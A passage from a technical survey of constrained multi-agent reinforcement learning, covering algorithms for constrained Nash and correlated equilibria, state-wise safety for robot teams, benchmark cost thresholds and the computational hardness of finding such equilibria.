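Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium directly. It starts from a feasible product policy. In each round, every agent solves a constrained single-agent problem to find a feasible reply to the others' current policies that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best one. Only the agent whose reply gains the most switches to it. The algorithm stops when no agent's computed reply gains more than $\varepsilon/2$, so no agent can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any feasible reply.

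Each switch raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total, so the algorithm stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For eight agents, two steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 320 rounds.

The policy must remain feasible throughout. If the algorithm allowed small violations along the way, it could get stuck at an infeasible policy.

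The algorithm does not always find the equilibrium with the highest potential. If the two drivers start at (B,A) with a threshold of 0.1, one of them switches to taking its nearer road a tenth of the time, and the algorithm then stops. That driver earns 0.1 and the other loses 0.1. An agent could make each switch gradually without breaking the limit, so every switch stays within one piece and the algorithm cannot reach the better one.

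For a single limit, Alatur and colleagues suggest finding the starting policy by minimising the cost over all joint policies. At least one cost-minimising policy is deterministic, so it is also a product policy. But (A,B) and (B,A) both cost 0, so this procedure could return either. Trying several starting policies and keeping the best result would reduce the risk of a poor result.

They also suggest a way to meet several limits when each cost is a sum of separate costs for the agents and the agents' states evolve independently. Each agent picks the policy that minimises its largest cost. This can fail when the limits differ. Suppose only one agent has any costs, the limits are 0 and 1, and the agent can choose between policies with costs (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The rule picks the second policy, which breaks the limit of 0, although the first policy meets both limits.

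### How slack affects learning

Agents that do not know the transition probabilities need samples. Alatur and colleagues assume the strong Slater condition, with a guaranteed slack of $\zeta > 0$. If the agents can sample transitions from any state and joint action, the number of samples they need grows as $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$, up to other factors. If they must learn by acting and stay within the limit throughout, it grows as $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$, where $c$ is at most $\zeta$. Each agent must then also be able to find a policy with slack $c$ whenever the others' policies change.

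In the two-road example, if one driver chooses a road by tossing a fair coin, the two drivers share a road with probability 1/2 whatever the other driver does, so $\zeta = \tau - 1/2$. Tightening the threshold from 0.6 to 0.55 halves $\zeta$ and quadruples the first bound. At thresholds of 0.5 or less, neither bound applies.

More generally, in one-shot games with a single common limit, a positive $\zeta$ keeps the set of feasible product policies connected, so the agents can move from any feasible policy to any other without breaking the limit. This works because one agent always has a feasible reply to whatever the others do and can adjust it gradually as their policies change. The agents may still stop at a poor equilibrium on the way, as they can in games without limits.

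### Tests on a grid and in a congestion game

Alatur and colleagues first tested the algorithm with two agents on a 4-by-4 grid. Both start in the same corner and have six steps to reach a target worth 10, with smaller rewards along the way. Meeting in any other cell costs 1, and the expected cost must be at most 0.1. Over 20 runs, the agents began with no collisions and settled within a few cycles at a cost close to 0.1. In the resulting policy, one agent always takes the same path, and the other takes a path that collides with it in a tenth of runs through the grid. A policy found by replacing the limit with a penalty on collisions had one collision every time, so its cost was ten times the limit.

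The second test has eight agents, four actions, and two states, one safe and one unsafe. Here, an action gives a higher reward when more agents choose it. The game lasts two steps and starts in the unsafe state half the time. The agents incur a cost of 1 if more than half of them choose the same action in the unsafe state at the first step. The threshold is 0.5.

As described, this limit has no effect, because the game begins in the unsafe state only half the time and the expected cost can never exceed 0.5. The measured cost rose from 0 to about 0.5 over 50 runs, as it would if the agents ignored the limit. The paper also notes that this game may not be an exact Markov potential game. Das and colleagues point to later guarantees for learning by best replies when a game is only close to an exact potential game and the size of the error is known.

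### Learning without seeing the other agents

Taking turns requires the agents to coordinate. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) instead lets all agents learn at once. Each agent sees the current state, its own action and reward, and the common cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

Their algorithm moves from the current policy $\pi_k$ to the policy $\pi$ that maximises

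$$\Phi(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi_k\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi_k\|^2 + \beta \le \tau.$$

The squared distance penalises large changes in both the potential and the cost. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough, each update becomes a convex problem, even though the original problem is not. The extra slack $\beta$ keeps the policy inside the limit. Near the limit, the agents can make only small changes.

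The agents solve each update approximately by trial and error. Each agent adjusts its own policy to increase its reward if the estimated cost is low enough, and to reduce the cost otherwise. This works without knowledge of the potential because, by definition, a small change in one agent's policy affects its own reward and the potential equally. The agents all need to know whether the current policy meets the limit, so the method does not cover costs that differ between agents. Agents that share one cost but have different thresholds can use the strictest threshold, provided they tell each other what it is.

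The method still needs some coordination. The agents must run the same algorithm and start from a joint policy that meets the limit with slack. At the end of each update, they must also pick the same intermediate policy at random, which requires a shared random number.

Jordan and colleagues prove that at least one policy in the sequence is, in expectation, a constrained Nash equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$, but the theorem does not identify which one. The number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 128 times as many. When agents take turns while exploring safely, it takes about 32 times as many. Jordan and colleagues find that the limit adds a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in both settings, compared with the best results for games without limits.

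The number of samples also grows polynomially as the slack shrinks, though the theorem does not give the exponent. Slack is defined differently here. From every policy that meets the limit with any slack, the agents must be able to find one that still has slack $\zeta$ after the distance penalty is added to its cost.

On the two roads, this slack shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches 0.5 from either side. The difficulty arises near the policy in which both drivers toss fair coins, where the two pieces of the feasible set meet. A small move from that policy increases the penalty by more than it reduces the cost. Below 0.5, the condition holds again within each piece, but an exact update still cannot cross between them. The policies allowed in each update form a convex set that contains the current policy and lies inside the feasible set, so they all belong to the same piece.

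Jordan and colleagues ran two simulations. In the first, two, four or eight factories choose between clean production, which earns a profit of 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, every factory pays a tax of 4 in the next round. To guarantee enough output, the expected total of clean choices must be at most 12. In the second simulation, electricity producers each sell between 0 and 4 units per step, and the expected total must be at most 16. In both, learning settled near a constrained Nash equilibrium, and the policies met the limits approximately or on average.

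### Cooperative teams

A common reward removes conflict between the agents but leaves the problem of independent randomising. Chen and colleagues show this with occupancy measures. Suppose two agents have two actions each. An occupancy measure $d$ comes from a product policy only if, in every state,

$$d(s,(1,1))\,d(s,(2,2)) = d(s,(1,2))\,d(s,(2,1)).$$

This condition is quadratic, so the problem is no longer a linear programme. The difficulty comes from having both several agents and a limit. With one agent, the condition disappears. If there are several agents but no limits, some best joint policy does not randomise and therefore satisfies the condition automatically.

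*On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (the title in the conference listing) argues that the team problem is hard from the form of the problem. No fast algorithm is known for general problems with linear and quadratic equations, but that does not prove that the team problem is hard.

Some methods give only approximate solutions. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) uses Lagrange multipliers and analyses the duality gap that remains after learning converges. For very large teams, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) show in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* that mean-field control, which replaces the individual agents with their distribution, still gives a good approximation under constraints.

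Chen and colleagues compare the price method with a direct method, which checks the requirements in each round. If the policy misses a requirement by more than a set tolerance, all agents adjust their policies to come closer to meeting it. Otherwise, they adjust them to increase the reward.

In the first example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward when they match. Both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 must each have a probability of at least 1/16. Under the best product policies, both agents choose 0 with probability 1/4, or both with probability 3/4, so they match 62.5% of the time. With a mediator, they could match every time. The price method switches between both always choosing 0 and both always choosing 1, each of which violates one requirement. The direct method, run with slightly stricter limits, came close to a best product policy from all five starting points tested,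 and its policies were feasible after about 2,500 rounds.

The second example reverses the result. The agents earn a reward only when both choose 0, but they must match at least 90% of the time. The feasible policies again form two pieces, one where both agents usually choose 0 and one where both usually choose 1. Suppose the agents start between the pieces, with one choosing 0 a fifth of the time and the other four-fifths. The direct method moves each agent towards what the other was doing by equal amounts, so their probabilities of choosing 0 always add to 1. The agents therefore never match more than half the time, and their policy never becomes feasible. The proof covers only starting points where the two probabilities add to 1. The price method finds the best policy in one round, because both agents always choosing 0 would be best even without the matching requirement.

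## Robot teams that must never collide: states with no safe way forward

The limits in the earlier sections applied to expected costs, so most of them allowed an occasional collision. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) uses such a limit for simulated robots. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the expected discounted total must be at most a threshold. One task uses a threshold of 0.2, which allows one run in five to begin with a collision. It also allows a collision in every run if the collision comes after about 160 steps, when its discounted cost is below 0.2.

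*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter constraint, which limits the expected cost at each step. Any limit above zero still permits collisions. A limit of 0.01 per step, for example, allows an average of ten collisions in 1,000 steps.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require safety at every moment. They study teams whose members share a reward. Let $g(x)$ be the amount by which state $x$ breaks a limit, such as the required distance between two robots minus the actual distance. The team must keep $g(x_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$. (Li and Azizan use the opposite sign and require a margin of at least 0.)

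A threshold of 0 on the expected total cost would also rule out every collision, since costs are never negative. But it makes learning with a Lagrange multiplier difficult. The multiplier rises whenever the expected cost is positive and can never fall, because no policy has a cost below the threshold. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) cites earlier work on unstable training in this setting and reformulates the problem to avoid the instability.

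### When braking comes too late

A robot moving at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 2 m/s and 1 m/s², that is 2 m. Suppose the robot is heading straight for a wall 1.5 m away and cannot turn. It has not touched anything, so its state is allowed. But even with full braking it will hit the wall one second later, at a speed of $\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 1.5} = 1$ m/s.

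A rule that only forbids touching the wall therefore takes effect too late. The robot needs to stay in states where its distance from the wall is at least $v^2/2a$. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between states that are safe now and states from which a policy stays safe.

With two robots, whether one can avoid a collision also depends on what the other does. Suppose they approach each other in a narrow corridor, each at 2 m/s with the same brakes. If both brake, they need a gap of 4 m. If one never brakes, the other has to stop and then reverse until it reaches 2 m/s, which requires a gap of 8 m. At 6 m, the robots can avoid a collision if both brake, but neither can guarantee it alone.

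### Finding the states that stay safe

Li and Azizan look for the set of states from which the team can meet the limits forever. Control theorists call this a controlled invariant set. The first step is to measure the risk of each state under a given joint policy $\pi$:

$$W^\pi(x) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^{t+1} g(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and the current state and joint action fully determine the next state. The risk is positive if the policy ever breaks a limit after starting from $x$, and it is larger if the violation happens sooner or is more severe. If the policy never breaks a limit, the risk is exactly 0, because discounting shrinks any safety margin towards zero.

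The risk of a state follows from the risk of the next state $x'$:

$$W^\pi(x) = \gamma \max\{\,g(x),\; W^\pi(x')\,\}.$$

Applying this equation repeatedly, from any initial guess, gives the correct risks. The agents then take turns in random order. On its turn, each agent picks the action in every state that leads to the lowest risk, given the others' latest choices, and keeps its current action if there is a tie. The team then evaluates the new joint policy and repeats the process.

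With ten agents and two actions each, each round requires comparing 20 actions per state instead of 1,024 joint actions. Li and Azizan prove that the risk never rises in any state, so the set of safe states never shrinks. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can lower the risk by changing its policy alone.

This equilibrium can exclude states that the team could keep safe. Suppose two robots carry a heavy load down a ramp, and the load stops only if both of them brake. If both begin by not braking, neither can stop the load alone, so both keep their current action and the algorithm classifies the ramp as unsafe. It would have classified the ramp as safe if both had begun by braking. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the result depends on the initial policy and the order of updates. In states outside the safe set they have found, the agents ignore the reward and only try to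 reduce risk, even though some of those states may be safe under another policy.

### Restricting each agent's actions

Each agent has two policies, one for safety and one for the task. The safety policies determine the current safe set $S$. Within $S$, a joint action is allowed if it keeps the team in $S$. From any state in $S$ the team could switch to its safety policies, so it can stay safe forever while it pursues reward.

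Whether one agent's action is allowed depends on what the others do. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. If both updated their task policies at once, each might decide to go because the other was waiting, and they would collide. Li and Azizan's agents therefore update one at a time:

1. The safety policies improve, and the safe set may grow.
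2. In states outside the previous safe set, the task policies copy the safety policies.
3. The team works out the expected reward of the current task policies.
4. In each state of the new safe set, the agents take turns choosing the allowed action with the highest reward, given the others' latest choices.

At the doorway, the first robot to update goes, and the second has to keep waiting. Every agent always has an allowed action, because its current action is still safe after the others have updated. The update order determines which robot goes and which waits, and either outcome is an equilibrium.

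Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a constrained Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy without making some state in the safe set unsafe. As in the earlier games with a common reward, an equilibrium exists whenever at least one policy satisfies the constraints, so their contribution is a procedure that reaches one. The equilibrium it reaches may still be poor, for the same reason that the two drivers could get stuck on the wrong roads.

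### Feasibility as a property of a state

When a limit applies to expected cost, feasibility depends on the threshold and on where runs begin. Suppose that 5% of runs start with the robot 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, too close to stop, and the rest start far away. The lowest possible crash rate is then 5%, so a threshold of 0.04 is infeasible. A threshold of 0.1 is feasible, but it also allows crashes in another 5% of all runs, where the robot started in a safe state and could have avoided crashing. If 20% of runs started too close to the wall, a threshold of 0.1 would be infeasible too.

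If the limit applies at every moment, whether a state is recoverable doesn't depend on how often runs start there. The state near the wall is unrecoverable, so no policy can keep every run safe. Li and Azizan's method pursues reward from recoverable starting states and reduces risk from the others.

Papers differ on what makes a whole policy feasible. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the policy to be safe from every state where a run might start. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning* requires safety from only one state, so a feasible policy may still be unsafe from the states where the robot usually starts.

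Random events make the requirement much stricter. Li and Azizan extend their method to random transitions by taking the worst outcome that has any chance of happening. At the first road crossing, the next state always has at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the safe set is empty. Every joint policy has the same worst-case risk, so the method would not favor constant peace, which is unsafe 10% of the time, over constant mutual aggression, which is unsafe 50% of the time. A limit on average cost is more useful there.

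The designer still has to choose the limits that define an allowed state. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the wall, it has to start braking at least $0.5 + v^2/2a$ away, so at 2 m/s the states between 2 m and 2.5 m from the wall are no longer safe.

### Tests on simulated robots

The proofs assume finitely many states and exact calculations. For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan use MADAC, a method in which neural networks estimate the rewards and risks. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantees do not apply to MADAC.

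Safe states have a risk of exactly 0, which is hard to distinguish from a small positive number. A violation of size 1 that is 100 steps away has a risk of 0.36 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only 0.00002 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. MADAC also replaces the restriction on actions with a weighted penalty on risk. With exact risks, this weight could never fall, just like the weight on cost at a threshold of 0. Li and Azizan leave out a term that other papers include in the definition of risk. That term would give states well inside the safe set a negative risk, which would ease both problems.

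They tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each in two versions. The agents in these tests are groups of joints in a single robot, so no separate robots could collide with each other. All the robots have to move forward as fast as possible:

| Robot | Agents | Limits at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | Torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | Torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
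| Ant | 2 or 4 | Torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, no flipping over, no contact with zigzag walls |

The experiments compared MADAC with HAPPO and HASAC, which ignore the limits, and with two safe methods from Gu and colleagues, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO restricts each policy update to keep estimated costs within a threshold, while MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost. Each method was run five times on each task. HAPPO and HASAC heavily violated the limits on every task. MADAC earned much more reward than either safe method, with as few violations or fewer. On Ant, its reward was close to HASAC's.

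Li and Azizan publish these results as learning curves, without a table of final rewards or violations, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. MADAC was not safe during learning. On HalfCheetah, it first learned to run too fast and later slowed to meet the limit, while MACPO had fewer violations early on.

The comparison may also favour MADAC because the two older methods aim to meet a threshold on total cost. Li and Azizan took their settings from Gu and colleagues' code and do not list the thresholds. If these were above zero, the older methods were allowed some of the violations. Li and Azizan do not report what happens when the limits on angle, height or speed change.

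### Cost thresholds in Gu and colleagues' benchmarks

Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs and thresholds. In theory, their agents update one at a time, and each changes its policy only slightly, so that the change breaks no agent's threshold even in the worst case. If the first joint policy is feasible, all later ones are too, and the team's reward never falls.

This proof allows only tiny steps. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and no single action changes an agent's expected future cost by more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy can then move at most 0.0000025 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance. MACPO, the practical version, allows an average distance of 0.0065 on most of the tasks, more than 2,000 times as much. MACPO also estimates costs from samples. If no permitted update appears to meet the threshold, it takes a step aimed only at reducing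 cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that these practical updates do not guarantee that every run meets the threshold.

The thresholds vary widely between tasks:

| Task | A step costs 1 if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | The robot is within 1.8 m of a wall or topples over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant | The same | 1 |
| ManyAgent Ant, wider corridor with folded walls | The same | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | The robot is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
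| TwoArmPegInHole | The peg enters an unsafe area | 30 |

These thresholds allow the robots to spend between 0.2% and 30% of discounted time in unsafe states. Gu and colleagues do not explain how they chose these values, and they did not try different thresholds on the same task. The two ManyAgent Ant thresholds apply to different corridors, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the threshold from that of the walls.

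In the main tests, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced costs to zero or nearly zero. The thresholds were therefore slack at the end of training, so the results do not show how much a binding threshold would reduce reward. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, which ignored the costs.

### One budget for seven tasks

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) adds communication between agents. Each agent predicts whether it will soon incur a cost and, if the predicted risk is high enough, posts its position, what it intends to do and whether it will give way. The other agents can read up to three such messages before they act. A penalty on cost pushes the team's total cost towards its budget.

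The budget is 25 per run in all seven tasks. Patel and Truong do not say why, but *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the native cost limit of Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark on which their tasks build. After 3 million training steps, the average results over three runs were:

| Task | MAPPO, ignores cost: return / cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | Co2PO: return / cost |
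|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 3,068 / 667 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,018 / 15.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 3,381 / 806 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 |
| Ant, 2 agents | 1,386 / 286 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,330 / 13.8 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,486 / 342 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11.3 |
| AntMultiGoal-0 | 2.4 / 0 | 6.1 / 0 | 8.1 / 0 |
| AntMultiGoal-1 | 1.7 / 78 | 1.9 / 56 | 2.6 / 79 |
| AntMultiGoal-2 | 1.6 / 83 | 1.2 / 76 | 1.1 / 71 |

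In the first four tasks, Co2PO used more of the budget than MAPPO-Lagrangian and earned 4% to 28% more. MAPPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight started almost eight times as high as Co2PO's and changed in much smaller steps, which could have made MAPPO-Lagrangian more cautious. But when Patel and Truong removed the shared messages from Co2PO in two of these tasks, its best return within the budget fell to about the same level as MAPPO-Lagrangian's. This suggests that the messages account for most of the gain in those two tasks.

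In the same four tasks, between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation runs exceeded the cost budget of 25, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. These figures seem to cover all of training, not just the final policy. On Ant with two agents, Co2PO took an average of about 2.8 million of the 3 million steps to first meet the budget.

The same budget of 25 had no effect in the first of the three AntMultiGoal tasks, where even methods that ignored cost incurred none. No method met it in the other two. It may still have been feasible there, and Patel and Truong attribute the failure to limited training. In AntMultiGoal-1, HAPPO, which ignored cost, had both the highest return (8.8) and the lowest cost (47) of the five methods. The other four could therefore have improved on both, so a conflict between reward and safety does not explain their results.

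Patel and Truong varied only how many steps ahead the agents predict danger, and did not report any tests with a different budget. Predicting eight steps ahead instead of none cut the average final cost in the first four tasks from 19.3 to 9.4, with slightly higher returns.

The clearest evidence on changing the safety limit comes from single agents. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for vision-based agents, tested a penalty-based method under several limits. The method stayed close to each limit, and tighter limits gave lower rewards. The size of the loss can depend heavily on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a cost limit of 20 left almost no return on two tasks but allowed returns of more than 2,000 on three running and walking robots.

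## How constraints make equilibria harder to compute

The robot teams had to find safe policies by trial and error. Some equilibria are hard to compute even when every payoff and cost is known. The difficulty depends on whether the designer wants a feasible correlated equilibrium or a constrained one.

### What a linear programme can find

A normal-form game, such as Chicken, lasts one step and gives each player a payoff for every joint action. Finding a feasible correlated equilibrium in such a game is a linear programme, because the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and both the conditions for obeying the mediator and the expected cost are linear in these probabilities. With two players and ten actions each, the programme has 100 unknowns, 180 obedience conditions and one condition per threshold.

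A constrained correlated equilibrium only has to be stable against feasible deviations. Which deviations are feasible depends on the policy, so they cannot be listed before the policy is chosen. Testing a given policy still takes only one linear programme per player. However, the average of two constrained equilibria may not be a constrained equilibrium, as in the Chicken example, so a single linear programme cannot describe the whole set.

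Running the linear programme first still makes sense, because every feasible correlated equilibrium is also a constrained one. In Chicken with a minimum total payoff, this gives an equilibrium for every minimum up to 14.29. The harder problem arises when no equilibrium of the original game meets the threshold, or when the designer wants a better equilibrium than the original ones that meet it.

### Finding the best constrained equilibrium

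In 2023, Bernasconi and colleagues studied this problem for normal-form games in which each player has its own list of costs. Their equilibrium definition depends on the set $\Phi$ of deviations that players may consider. It gives the constrained correlated equilibrium when $\Phi$ contains every randomised rule, and a constrained coarse correlated equilibrium when $\Phi$ contains only rules that ignore the mediator's recommendation. In the coarse version, players decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. They assume the strong Slater condition with some margin $\rho$, so an equilibrium always exists.

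They prove that finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so few researchers would expect a fast algorithm for it. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the highest possible total payoff. The result also holds for approximate equilibria if the gain a player is still allowed from deviating shrinks as the number of actions grows.

The proof turns a hard network problem into a game. Suppose a network of 10,000 nodes either contains 1,000 nodes with no links between them, or has no such set of 10 or more. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard for networks in general. In the game, Player 2 earns 1 whenever Player 1 stays put, so a high total payoff requires Player 1 to stay put often. Player 1 also has a tempting alternative action for each node. By randomising suitably, Player 2 can make up to 9,000 of these actions unprofitable, and the thresholds must rule out the remaining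 1,000 or more. A node's threshold rules out its action if Player 2 sometimes picks that node but never picks a node linked to it. A high-paying equilibrium therefore reveals a large set of nodes with no links between them.

The costs in this proof are the same for both players, so optimising is hard under common constraints too.

### Searching over prices

The prices from the Lagrangian method make the problem more manageable. With one threshold per player and a positive margin $\rho$, a feasible policy $p$ is a constrained correlated equilibrium exactly when each player $i$ has some price $\lambda^i \ge 0$ such that

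$$V^i(p) \ge V^i(\phi \circ p) - \lambda^i\,[\,C^i(\phi \circ p) - \tau^i\,] \quad \text{for every deviation } \phi.$$

For fixed Lagrange multipliers, these conditions are linear in $p$. The constrained equilibria therefore form a union of convex sets, one for each combination of multipliers. Two equilibria that require different multipliers can lie in different sets, so their average may not be an equilibrium.

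Bernasconi and colleagues use this to build an algorithm that solves a linear programme for each combination of Lagrange multipliers on a grid and keeps the best result. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player's multipliers need to add up to more than $1/\rho$. The algorithm returns a policy from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and whose value is at least that of the best exact equilibrium.

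For two players with one threshold each, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the grid has 1,001 prices per player and about a million pairs. With two thresholds each, it has about two million price combinations per player and four trillion pairs. The running time is polynomial if the numbers of players and thresholds are fixed, but this method soon becomes impractical as thresholds are added.

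A different analysis of the grid gives a better bound when there are many thresholds. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and a fixed number of players, the running time is quasi-polynomial. It is the size of the game raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so it becomes polynomial if the number of actions is also fixed.

The problem is much easier if the cost of a deviation does not depend on the policy, because the equilibria then form a convex set and an algorithm can find the best one exactly in polynomial time. This condition holds when each player's costs depend only on its own action and players can only accept or ignore the mediator's whole plan. An example of such a cost constraint is a limit on how often each device may use a server, counting only that device's own requests.

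Players can also learn such an equilibrium without a central solver. Each player repeatedly adjusts its play using only its own feasible deviations, and after $T$ rounds their average joint play is an equilibrium to within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof of this bound no longer works in general if players can respond to individual recommendations, because the cost of disobeying a recommendation then depends on how often the mediator makes it.

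### Finding any constrained equilibrium

The 2023 paper left open whether a fast algorithm could find a constrained equilibrium, not necessarily the best one. This problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, because an equilibrium always exists under the paper's assumption and a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. If such a problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

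In 2025, Bernasconi and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. These problems can be pictured as a huge collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a chain starts, the task is to find an end of a chain. An end must exist, but the obvious way to find it is to follow the arrows, and the chain may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for either problem would give one for the other.

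The proof uses constraints to remove the advantage of correlation. In its simplest form, Row and Column have the same actions and opposite payoffs. Row's constraints require it to play each action as often as Column does, while Column has no constraints. Each player can only follow the mediator or ignore it completely.

Let $z$ be a constrained equilibrium, $B(z)$ Column's expected payoff and $h$ the list of frequencies that both players share. If Row ignores the mediator, it must still use the frequencies $h$. Column can switch to any frequencies $y$. Write $h^\top B y$ for Column's expected payoff when Row uses $h$ and Column independently uses $y$. The two equilibrium conditions are then

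$$-B(z) \ge -h^\top B h \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(z) \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Adding them cancels $B(z)$, the only term that depends on how the players' actions are correlated. What remains is

$$h^\top B h \ge h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y,$$

so $h$ is a best reply to itself. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The matrix $B$ can be chosen so that finding such an $h$ solves any given two-player game.

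For example, in a zero-sum version of Chicken, Column earns its usual payoff and Row earns the negative of that payoff. Without constraints, Row is always aggressive and Column always gives way, so their frequencies do not match and the linear programme for feasible correlated equilibria has no solution. With the matching rule, $h$ must be the randomised Nash equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, in which both players are peaceful 60% of the time. The two conditions also fix Column's payoff at 6, so the only possible joint distribution is the one where the players randomise independently. Correlation therefore cannot benefit them, although a mediator could raise both players' payoffs in ordinary Chicken.

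### What the full proof assumes

The full proof starts from a network of players in which each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a network is PPAD-complete even if each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The proof replaces each player with a left copy and a right copy. Left copies play only against right copies, with opposed payoffs, and each left copy must match the frequencies of its own right copy. (The printed formula for these costs repeats one case where it should reverse the two players' roles.)

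Without the matching rule, a linear programme can find an equilibrium of this new game in polynomial time, so the computational difficulty comes entirely from the constraints.

The matching can be approximate, but the errors must be small. If the original network has 100 players, each with two actions and three neighbours, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the Nash equilibrium requires frequencies to match within $\varepsilon/1200$ and gains from deviating to stay below $\varepsilon/400$. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether the problem is still hard for large networks with few actions if these tolerances stay fixed as the network grows.

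They also assume that, whatever the joint policy, every player has a deviation that meets its own thresholds. They call this assumption a promise because it may be hard to check from a description of the game. The matching rule satisfies it, since a left copy can always imitate its twin's frequencies. Ni and colleagues' game without an equilibrium violates it, so the hardness does not come from games that have no equilibrium.

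Bernasconi and colleagues show that finding an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise independently, is in PPAD. Such an equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium, so finding a constrained correlated equilibrium is in PPAD too. This problem is therefore as hard as finding a constrained Nash equilibrium, up to polynomial factors.

The 2025 result also suggests that the quasi-polynomial algorithm from 2023 cannot be improved much. For two players with $k$ actions each and a fixed $\varepsilon$, that algorithm takes time of order $k^{\log k}$. With natural logarithms and constants ignored, this is about $10^9$ steps for 100 actions and $5 \times 10^{20}$ for 1,000. Every algorithm needs nearly this long in the worst case if the standard PPAD problem of following a chain takes exponential time and the permitted violation of the thresholds shrinks as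 $k$ grows.

### Whether common constraints help

The proof relies on constraints that bind only one player. If Column also had to obey the matching rule, neither player could change its frequencies alone. Finding an equilibrium would then be trivial, because any policy in which both players randomised independently with the same frequencies would be one, including the policy where both always play the first action.

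Ni and colleagues ask whether common constraints avoid the hardness in general, and the question still appears to be open. Common constraints do help in normal-form games that have a potential, such as congestion games. If the table of joint actions is small enough to write out, a linear programme can find the feasible correlated policy with the highest expected potential, and this policy is a constrained correlated equilibrium.

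This method doesn't let a designer choose which equilibrium it finds. Finding the one with the highest total payoff may still be NP-hard.

### Polytope games

Correlated equilibria can also be hard to compute even when the players have no shared costs. In a polytope game, linear inequalities define the strategies available to each player. Suppose a driver passes 30 forks in a row and chooses one of two roads at each. The driver has about a billion possible routes, but 60 numbers can describe how often the driver takes each road. A linear programme with an unknown for every combination of the players' routes would be far too large.

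*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, even with a fixed number of players. The result applies to equilibria that an algorithm can write out as a list of reasonable length. The hardness proof is unconditional if the permitted gain from deviating is exponentially small in the size of the game. If the permitted gain shrinks only polynomially, the proof depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture, but the paper treats the polynomial case as conditional until human experts have verified that proof.

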